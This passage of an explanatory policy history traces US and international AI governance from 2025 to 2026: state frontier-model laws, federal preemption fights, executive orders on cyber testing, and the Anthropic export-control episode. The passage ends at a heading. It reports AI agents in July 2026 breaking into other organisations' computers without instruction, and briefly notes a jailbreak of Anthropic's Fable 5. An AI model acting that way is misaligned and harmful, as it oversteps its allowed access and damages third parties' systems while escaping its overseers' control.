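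Governments also fear falling behind, even when Washington isn't threatening them. The French and German campaign of 2023 took place while Biden was still promoting AI safety. The fear is strongest in the two leading countries. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies through a treaty when it could regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept outside inspection of its models. Smaller AI powers worry that they would lose investment or access to American models under strict rules. Leicht told Perrigo that frontier AI is so concentrated in the United States and China that other countries have little leverage to force a global conversation.

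Many developing countries have a different objection. They have no frontier developers and want computing power, data and models that work in their languages. To them, a summit on catastrophic risk can look like a discussion among rich countries about whether others should get the technology. The Delhi summit's slogan was "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, told Perrigo that no credible summit in the West would have used it, and she liked the change.

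These governments mostly want the agenda to cover both safety and development. Kenya belongs to the network of institutes, and the Delhi Declaration also endorsed secure AI. But the change of agenda can also suit companies and host governments. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, complained that the Delhi summit promoted a "narrative of inevitability" and barely discussed job losses, to which India's large technology workforce may be especially vulnerable.

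A promise of access might win over a country that wants development, but it would do little to reassure one that fears losing a race or angering Trump. Burnham's proposed G20 agreement will have to address all these concerns, because the United States, China, India and the EU are all members and the group normally decides by consensus.

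## July 2025 to March 2026: the fight over state laws splits both parties

The Trump administration also wanted American states to stop regulating AI. With Biden's order gone, no federal rule required frontier developers to guard against catastrophe, and states became the main source of binding AI safety rules. S&P Global cites a count of 145 AI-related state laws in 2025, over 50 per cent more than the year before. Two of them, in California and New York, dealt with catastrophic risks from frontier models.

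The White House and its allies in Congress responded by seeking preemption, meaning a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. They tried a budget bill, a defence bill, an executive order and finally a proposal for new legislation.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz, who had earlier blocked a statute for the US testing centre, took charge of the clause in the Senate.

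Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. Everything in such a bill has to affect the budget, so Cruz tied the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband grants, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. States that wanted the money could not regulate AI.

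Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats and Democrats were united against the clause, so four Republican votes were enough to remove it. Some Republicans valued their own states' AI laws or did not want to put popular internet grants at risk (Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025)). Others worried about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights (The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025)).

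Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws, but then backed out, saying there were "problems with the language". Cruz complained that the deal could have "passed easily" and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement" (WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn and several colleagues to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote against the amendment (Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*).

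Opposition to the clause was weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove it once he had lost, and the five-year version might well have passed a few days earlier.

Most Republican governors had also written to Congress against the moratorium, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary. Parents whose children had died after online harms opposed it too. One mother said it would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity", according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. These opponents hardly mentioned catastrophic risk, but they were largely why the states kept their power to regulate frontier models.

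### What California and New York require

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, Scott Wiener's narrower replacement. It has the same threshold of 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to:

- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it
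- publish a report when they release a new frontier model, with a summary of their risk assessments
- tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger
- send the same office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It also protects employees who report such dangers.

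New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, in a form closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in December only after its sponsors accepted a rewrite based largely on SB 53. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. By December, one of the sponsors, Alex Bores, was running for Congress against heavy spending by an industry super PAC.

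| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

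Wiener also gave up independent audits. Under SB 53 the state can punish a developer that has no plan, ignores its plan or lies about it, but not one whose plan is merely weak. A developer can weaken its plan if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models. SB 53 also covers only the largest models, so that objection can't have been decisive. SB 53 differs mainly in making developers disclose what they do about risks, whereas SB 1047 would have made them liable if they did too little. The experts Newsom appointed after his veto had recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Many large developers had already published safety plans, so the new duties required little extra work, and Anthropic endorsed the bill without the hesitation it had shown over SB 1047.

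Newsom could also no longer cite federal work as a better alternative, as he had in his veto message. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a suitable federal reporting rule instead of its own, which partly answered companies' complaints about duplicate rules.

The pattern holds beyond these two states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. Such laws may change little at first, but they make it harder for a company to quietly drop a practice when it becomes expensive.

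### The defence bill and the December order

In November 2025 Trump called for a single federal standard, and Republican leaders considered adding a provision overriding state AI laws to the annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill almost every year, so it is a convenient place to attach measures that might fail on their own. But some Republicans wanted exceptions for state laws on child protection and fraud, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, and the leaders left the provision out.

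Trump signed an executive order on 11 December instead. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives three reasons for restraining the states: fifty sets of rules would be hard for companies to follow, especially start-ups; some states were forcing developers to build "ideological bias" into their models; and some state laws improperly regulated business beyond the state's borders.

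A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so Trump told federal agencies to put pressure on the states in other ways:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- States on that list would lose access to leftover money from a $42.45 billion broadband programme, as far as the law allowed. Agencies would also consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
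- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state ones.

The Commerce Department also had to look for laws that might compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. That could have included SB 53, which mostly requires companies to disclose information.

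David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto, was involved in almost all of this. Trump required the task force and the agencies to consult Sacks, and asked him and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to draft a federal law. Sacks therefore had more influence over AI policy than most cabinet members, but he ran no department and depended entirely on Trump's support.

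The order had weak legal foundations. Lawfare explains that it justified withholding broadband money by citing provisions about approving states' plans and using the grants. Congress wrote those provisions in 2021 to pay for internet connections, not to influence AI policy. The Institute for Law & AI expected the task force to rely partly on the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening interstate trade even where Congress has passed no law. But in 2023 the Supreme Court made such challenges harder to win by upholding a California law on pork production that mostly affected farmers in other states.

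### What the order achieved

The Commerce Department and the FTC missed their 11 March deadline, and more than a month later neither had published its document (Axios, *Trump's missed AI deadlines*, 2026). In June, Levy found no sign that the White House had withheld money from any state (*Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, 2026).

The administration did more in court, beginning with a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI filed against Colorado on 9 April. The suit challenged a 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, the only state law Trump had named in his order. The Justice Department (2026) asked to join two weeks later. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences between racial groups or sexes but let them discriminate to promote diversity. This was not one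 of the two legal arguments Trump had spelled out in December.

In May Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one that requires companies to tell people when AI influences an important decision about them. The lawsuit may have contributed to the change, but Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had been pressing for changes anyway. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that in July the administration was still citing the old law in a proposal against state AI rules.

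In August, the Justice Department also backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). This support is hard to reconcile with the White House's promise not to target state laws that protect consumers and children. Neither case concerned catastrophic risk, so neither directly threatened SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

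Threats worked better than lawsuits, but mainly on Republicans. Louisiana's legislature halted AI bills after the White House threatened the state's broadband funding (Broadband Breakfast, *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding*). In Utah, a bill modelled on the California and New York laws stalled after the White House told legislators in a one-sentence memo that it was "categorically opposed". Florida's House refused to advance an AI bill backed by the state's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, because its speaker thought Trump wanted to leave AI regulation to the federal government.

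Democratic states mostly kept legislating on AI. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week after Trump's order. In 2026, Illinois legislators almost unanimously passed a bill that borrowed from the California and New York laws and added an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own policies. Its sponsor told Levy, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." State legislators nationwide introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025.

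### The March 2026 framework

Sacks and Kratsios published their proposal on 20 March, and Sacks's 130-day term expired a few days later, according to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). He continued to speak for the policy. A month later he defended the Colorado lawsuit on X, and Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) still described him as Trump's AI adviser.

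The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is four pages of recommendations to Congress and has no legal force. If Congress adopted them, states could still enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children or consumers, decide where data centres go, and control their own use of AI. They could not regulate AI development or penalise developers for other people's illegal use of their models. The ban on regulating development would probably override most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

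Advocates of AI safety would have received little in return. The White House wanted national security agencies to have enough technical skill to understand frontier models and plan for their dangers, but it did not propose requiring developers to test models or report accidents. It also opposed creating any new federal body to make AI rules.

The administration argued, reasonably, that developing AI is "inherently interstate" and affects foreign policy. A company trains one model for the whole country, so California can in effect set rules for people who can't vote there. Republicans in Congress similarly complained that New York was becoming a "de facto national regulator" (S&P Global). But these arguments support federal rules on frontier models, and the White House was not proposing any.

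Congress had not passed a preemption law by early December 2026, although members of both parties had started to negotiate one. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, it would have imposed federal requirements on frontier developers and given the US testing centre a statutory basis. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that three state laws on frontier developers were at risk.

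Prominent members of both parties attacked the draft. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). It would override fewer state laws than the draft and had strong auditing provisions, which won the support of Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent audits. In a comment published by Capitol Releases, she called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far.

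By September Cruz was discussing a Senate bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that they were considering requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and allowing the federal government to block unsafe models. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had not published the bill's text.

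Supporters of preemption therefore had to offer much more in return than before. In June 2025 Cruz offered no federal safety rules in exchange for a ten-year moratorium, and fifteen months later he was negotiating over a power to stop a model's release. The earlier defeats were only part of the reason, because new models had also alarmed Congress since then. But if the moratorium had passed, supporters of federal rules would have had much less to bargain with.

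### Why Republicans disagreed

Sacks and his allies thought that state rules would slow American companies in a race with China and hurt start-ups most. They also saw many of the rules as progressive politics in disguise. After the Justice Department joined the Colorado case, Sacks wrote that models "should not be required to alter truthful output to comply with DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion policies). In October 2025, he had accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulations that would hurt its smaller competitors.

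Blackburn accepted preemption but wanted Congress to protect children and artists before states lost the power to do so. Two days before the White House released its framework, she published a 291-page draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Like the framework, it would create a national system, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes it as more prescriptive, and Alston & Bird, another firm, notes that it differs on copyright and developers' liability. It would also repeal Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from being sued over what their users post.

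Free-market conservatives disliked her approach. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* said her bill "flirts with the idea of nationalization of AI labs" and would give China the lead. But the institute did not think a federal law had to override every state AI law.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, came closer to the concerns of AI safety advocates. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory federal testing of advanced models, including for loss of human control. Hawley also wanted to ban AI companions for children. Populist commentators such as Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, saw preemption as a favour to technology billionaires at the expense of workers. DeSantis objected on more practical grounds that Washington wanted states to wait for federal rules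 it wasn't making.

These Republicans could unite against a moratorium that offered nothing in return, but a better offer might divide them. Blackburn's short-lived deal with Cruz was mainly about children and artists. A federal bill that satisfied her on those subjects could still override the states' rules on catastrophic risk.

### Where Democrats divided

Democrats voted together against the moratorium but disagreed about what they wanted instead. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) reports that some favoured a populist campaign against technology billionaires and data centres, while others wanted to look friendly to innovation. When House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries created a commission on AI policy, advocacy groups complained that its leaders had close ties to big technology companies.

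Democratic governors were often more cautious than Democratic legislators. Newsom, Hochul and Polis each vetoed or weakened an AI bill their party had passed. In Congress, Trahan and Klobuchar were willing to override some state laws in exchange for federal requirements, while other Democrats thought the June draft conceded too much.

### Why state laws were hard to pass and hard to remove

Power over AI in the United States is split between Congress, the president, the courts and fifty state governments, which slows down both sides. Advocates had to win over each state separately, and a governor could demand concessions even after the legislature had passed a bill. Companies could move their lobbying to whichever capital mattered most at the time.

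But their opponents had the same trouble when they tried to remove the laws. A year after Trump ordered his administration to challenge onerous state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, unlike Biden's order, were still in force or on course to take effect. He could not override them quickly without Congress, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* quotes Cruz as calling preemption an important priority for the president, but adding, "We'll see where the votes are in Congress."

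Advocates did not need to win in all fifty states, because most leading American developers are based in California and want to do business in New York. Similar laws in several states protect against a change of governor or a defeat in one state's courts, but Congress could override them all with a single statute.

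## April to July 2026: Washington returns to testing frontier models

In March 2026 the Trump administration still offered no federal safety rules for frontier models. By the end of June it had ordered classified tests of new models, forced Anthropic to take its two best models offline and persuaded OpenAI to limit a launch. The main reason was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at breaking into software. But Trump gave most of the new work to security officials and the Treasury, and his administration treated the existing US testing centre worse than before.

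### What Mythos could do

Anthropic said in April that Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). In one test, the model compromised a browser so that a hacker's website could read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave access to about 40 organisations, including Apple and JPMorgan, so that they could repair important systems before other developers caught up.

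On 7 April, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos. The Bank of Canada held a similar meeting that week.

Earlier warnings about frontier models had mostly concerned future dangers. Critics of SB 1047 called such harms speculative, and in 2025 Lutnick told the US testing centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". Mythos met that standard because anyone with access could use it to find flaws in existing software. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) reports that Mozilla used it, along with other models, to find about 270 bugs in Firefox. Banks were also at risk, and a powerful member of the cabinet already looked after their interests.

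Some cybersecurity experts thought the panic was premature. Mozilla said that the software it had built around the models was extremely important to its results, and that older models had also found complex, previously unknown flaws. But OpenAI soon released GPT-5.5-Cyber, which had capabilities similar to those of Mythos, so officials could not treat them as unique to one company.

Opinion had also begun to change before April. In February the head of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, an advocacy group, said that "the political winds have shifted in our direction" (quoted in Klare 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*).

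### Who gained influence in the White House

The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it needed the company's help. In February Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts, and the dispute went to court. By late April the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying agency in Hegseth's department, was still using Anthropic's Mythos model.

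Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, repaired some of the damage. They met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April, and the White House called the meeting "productive and constructive" (AFP's *White House hosts ‘productive’ visit with Anthropic CEO* (2026)). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the administration wanted wider access to Mythos. Wiles did not usually deal with AI policy, but she took Bessent's worries about the financial system seriously.

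Meanwhile, the White House was losing the two main architects of its light-touch policy, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. David Sacks had left for an outside advisory council, and Sriram Krishnan, another technology investor, planned to leave by the end of June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had been out of favour for going off message in television interviews, but he regained influence in June, when he signed the letter that took Anthropic's models offline.

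Politico described three camps in the White House, according to Raw Story's *West Wing hit by 3-way schism*. Sacks and his allies still wanted as few rules as possible. Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos because he feared China might get them. Bessent and Wiles wanted minimal regulation, but with developers letting the government check new models first. All three camps included senior officials with access to Trump, so none could settle the matter alone.

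### The order Trump cancelled and then signed

The disagreement became public in May. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said future models might have to go through a process "just like an FDA drug", meaning the government would approve them before release. Wiles and Sacks quickly played this down. Hassett then said nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

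Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, but cancelled the ceremony a few hours before it, after Sacks phoned him to object. Sacks no longer had a White House job, but he could still stop a policy that the treasury secretary had spent weeks promoting. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) reports that Sacks argued that AI companies were already letting the government test their models, and that the order might slow the companies down while the United States was only narrowly ahead of China. Trump gave reporters a similar explanation.

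Trump signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It gives the government 30 days to examine a model before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*.

The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three bodies 60 days to set up the new system: the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. They had to develop classified tests of how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to:

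- ask the government whether a model they were developing was covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they planned to release it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who would use the model to protect critical infrastructure

The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, so the government could have it for more than 30 days before the public does. Many reports wrongly described the period as 30 days before public release.

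The order also directed the Treasury to form, within 30 days, a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would coordinate the search for software flaws and distribute fixes. It stated that nothing in the section on frontier models authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | Those that the NSA's director judges to have advanced cyber capabilities |
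| What developers do | Report training plans, protection of model weights and results of their own safety tests | Let the government test the model before release |
| Compulsory | Yes | No |
| Who runs it | Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls Trump's order a sturdier foundation than Biden's, because a government test could measure whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Testing capability directly is better than counting computing operations, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. But the tests in Trump's order cover only cyberattacks, not biological weapons or loss of human control, and Uren had warned in May that the NSA was not expert in biological and chemical risks.

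The new system was also as easy to undo as Biden's.

### The export controls on Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, to the public in the second week of June. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, then found a "jailbreak", a way around those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Bessent about it on 11 June.

The next day Lutnick, on Trump's instructions, told Amodei to expect a letter imposing export controls. It arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5, even if they were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company said it could comply only by turning both models off for all customers. When Amodei phoned Lutnick to point this out,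 Lutnick replied that this was the goal (Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026)).

Anthropic said the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that experts already knew about, and Anthropic said other public models could find them too. It argued that no developer could make a model impossible to jailbreak, so applying this standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

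Administration officials thought Anthropic had been careless and dismissive. One told Axios (*They screwed us*) that the company had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Some weeks earlier, officials had threatened export controls after learning that a foreign telecoms firm with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had withdrawn that access without being threatened.

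Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June order. This was unfair, because the order was voluntary and the framework it called for was not due until August. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable's release.

The public evidence supports Anthropic on the technical question. Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal told PBS's Sy and Hudgins that many cybersecurity experts who had seen Amazon's report considered the government's response an overreaction. Dozens of researchers and technology workers signed an open letter saying the decision had taken the best models away from people defending computer systems. But the government also ran its own tests and may have known about dangers it did not disclose.

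Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to negotiate. The US testing centre and the NSA judged its first fixes inadequate, a US official told Axios, so the company made more. One agency head after another approved the changes, and the models came back on 1 July, after 19 days offline. The testers therefore had some say in when the models could return. They had much less influence over the decision to remove them, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, although the centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline.

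### Whether this was a licensing system

A licensing system would require developers to get the government's permission before releasing a model. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that Trump created one in practice while denying it on paper. He says no single step amounted to licensing, but together the steps let the president decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it.

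Conner calls the system voluntary "in name only", and his best evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June OpenAI released the model to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". OpenAI had agreed to the delay, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models. In early July the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called a green light for a broad launch.

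Some conservatives agreed. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the order itself a de facto involuntary licensing regime. Adam Thierer, a libertarian, was more worried about favouritism. In the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), he said the administration's priority seemed to be "first and foremost taking down Anthropic". The later request to OpenAI suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the whole explanation, though it may have made the first intervention harsher.

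The administration could answer that it had blocked only one company's models, under an existing power, for less than three weeks. A White House official told Axios that innovation was still the top priority, "but our hands were tied". Conner himself accepts that the controls may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. Still, both leading developers needed the government's approval for a full release that summer, so "licensing" fairly describes what happened, though the process had no published standard, no deadline for decisions and no clear way to appeal.

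Many AI safety advocates wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. Anthropic did too, provided the law set out a fair and transparent process. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called Trump's approach "the worst version" of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after the model was in use. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with public disclosure and court review.

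The government finalised its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. In an October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

### Bessent against the national cyber director

By June few people in the administration opposed testing frontier models for cyber risks. Officials were fighting over who should be in charge, and the main rivals were Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

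Cairncross had the better formal claim, because Congress created his office in 2021 to coordinate the government's response to cyber threats. But Bessent worried that Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect banks and critical infrastructure, and Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. Axios reported that their clash deepened after the controls on Anthropic, an episode in which Jassy had taken his warning to Bessent first.

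Cairncross was in a weak position. He told the Senate at his confirmation hearing that he had no technical background in cybersecurity. His office had 85 staff, and Trump proposed cutting its budget by $3 million. Frazier argues that the law gave the director broad responsibilities but few powers of his own, so his influence depended on how much the president trusted him. He recommends that Congress give the office clear responsibility for leading the response to new cyber risks.

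Lewis found that a statute may help an agency survive. But the agency can still lose control of its policy area to a cabinet secretary who is closer to the president, as happened to Cairncross's office.

Neither man won outright. The June order put the Treasury first among the bodies designing the framework, but it gave the final say on which models were covered to the NSA's director, who had to consult Cairncross. In the weeks after Mythos appeared, Cairncross had also proposed a new centre for evaluating models under the director of national intelligence, which would have competed directly with the Commerce Department's testing centre. The Washington Post's sources described a "knife fight" between Commerce and national security aides.

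The government still acted, but the rivalry made its actions hard to predict. One technology industry source told Axios in May that companies needed some clarity about how to handle the next breakthrough and did not want to recreate the process "on the fly" each time.

### How the testing centre lost ground

The administration replaced the director of the US testing centre (then called CAISI), hid the centre's new agreements and stopped it from publishing its results. It did this even though CAISI looked like the obvious body to run the new tests. The centre had been evaluating frontier models since 2024, and AI companies were used to working with it.

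In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. The Washington Post, cited by MeriTalk, reported that the administration asked him to resign when the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. According to Transformer, this happened four days into his tenure.

The Commerce Department gave a milder account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still "in the onboarding process" when the department selected someone else. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

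The two accounts are partly compatible, since a new employee may still be completing paperwork in his first week, but they differ on who made the decision and why. The department did not explain why it rejected a man it had just chosen. His links to Anthropic are a plausible reason, given the company's fight with the Pentagon. If they were the reason, the better relations that Bessent and Wiles were building with Anthropic did not extend to letting a former employee run the centre.

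Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns. In early May the centre announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. Days later, officials told its staff to take down the web page, without explaining why.

In June the administration told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies put the new order into effect. Officials including Cairncross gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. The centre could still test models and share its findings inside the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

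There is a good argument for keeping some results secret, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help attackers. But a blanket ban also covers results that are safe to publish, and makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the centre is doing its job.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's work on cyber risks but wanted the centre to work alongside the agency and publish as much as possible, arguing that open results helped American researchers and developers. He also pointed out that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. The centre's testing of Chinese models had helped it survive in 2025, and now gave a Republican a reason to defend it.

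The centre also had little money. Transformer puts its funding for 2026 at about $15 million: $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The UK institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. In the safety documents for their newest models, OpenAI and Anthropic credited the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. The centre still employed respected experts, including Paul Christiano, but other agencies did not have to follow their advice.

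In the last week of June, the House Science Committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give the centre a statutory basis and let Congress spend up to $20 million on it. Members had hoped for an amount closer to the $100 million in the draft Great American AI Act, but House rules limited them to $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that the bill would let the centre do roughly what it was already doing, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

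Fall resigned in July after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure on 20 July and named Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, as acting head, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. The centre was again without a permanent director, less than two weeks before the new testing framework was due.

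## August to December 2026: a voluntary pact and closer White House control

In July 2026, AI agents that companies were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems, although nobody had told them to attack these targets. This changed the political argument. Claude Mythos had alarmed officials in April because people could misuse it. The July break-ins were a small but real example of humans losing control of AI, a danger that opponents of safety rules had often called speculative.

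Trump responded by getting six companies to sign a voluntary safety pact instead of imposing a binding rule. He also brought federal AI policy, including the US testing centre, under closer White House control.

### The unpublished testing framework

When the break-ins happened, officials were already preparing the voluntary tests that Trump had ordered in June through Executive Order 14409. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would discuss it at the White House the next day, but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes the tests as assessing whether frontier models can carry out cyberattacks.

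Officials had designed the framework for a different problem from the July escapes, though it looked like a prompt response to them. A test of hacking ability measures what a model could do for an attacker, not whether it will attack someone on its own initiative. The order also offers the government access to a model shortly before outside partners get it, whereas the July agents escaped during companies' own testing.

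The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, CBS News reported. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information, a technology news site.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description of the tests could help a developer prepare a model to pass them. But the administration could explain which models the framework covers, how long a review takes and what happens if a model does badly. Unless it does, companies that officials have not briefed can't plan for a review, and outsiders can't tell whether the briefed companies are cooperating. Patashnik argues that reforms last when people build plans and businesses around them. That is hard to do with rules they have not read, so secrecy may also make the framework easier to abandon.

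### What six companies promised

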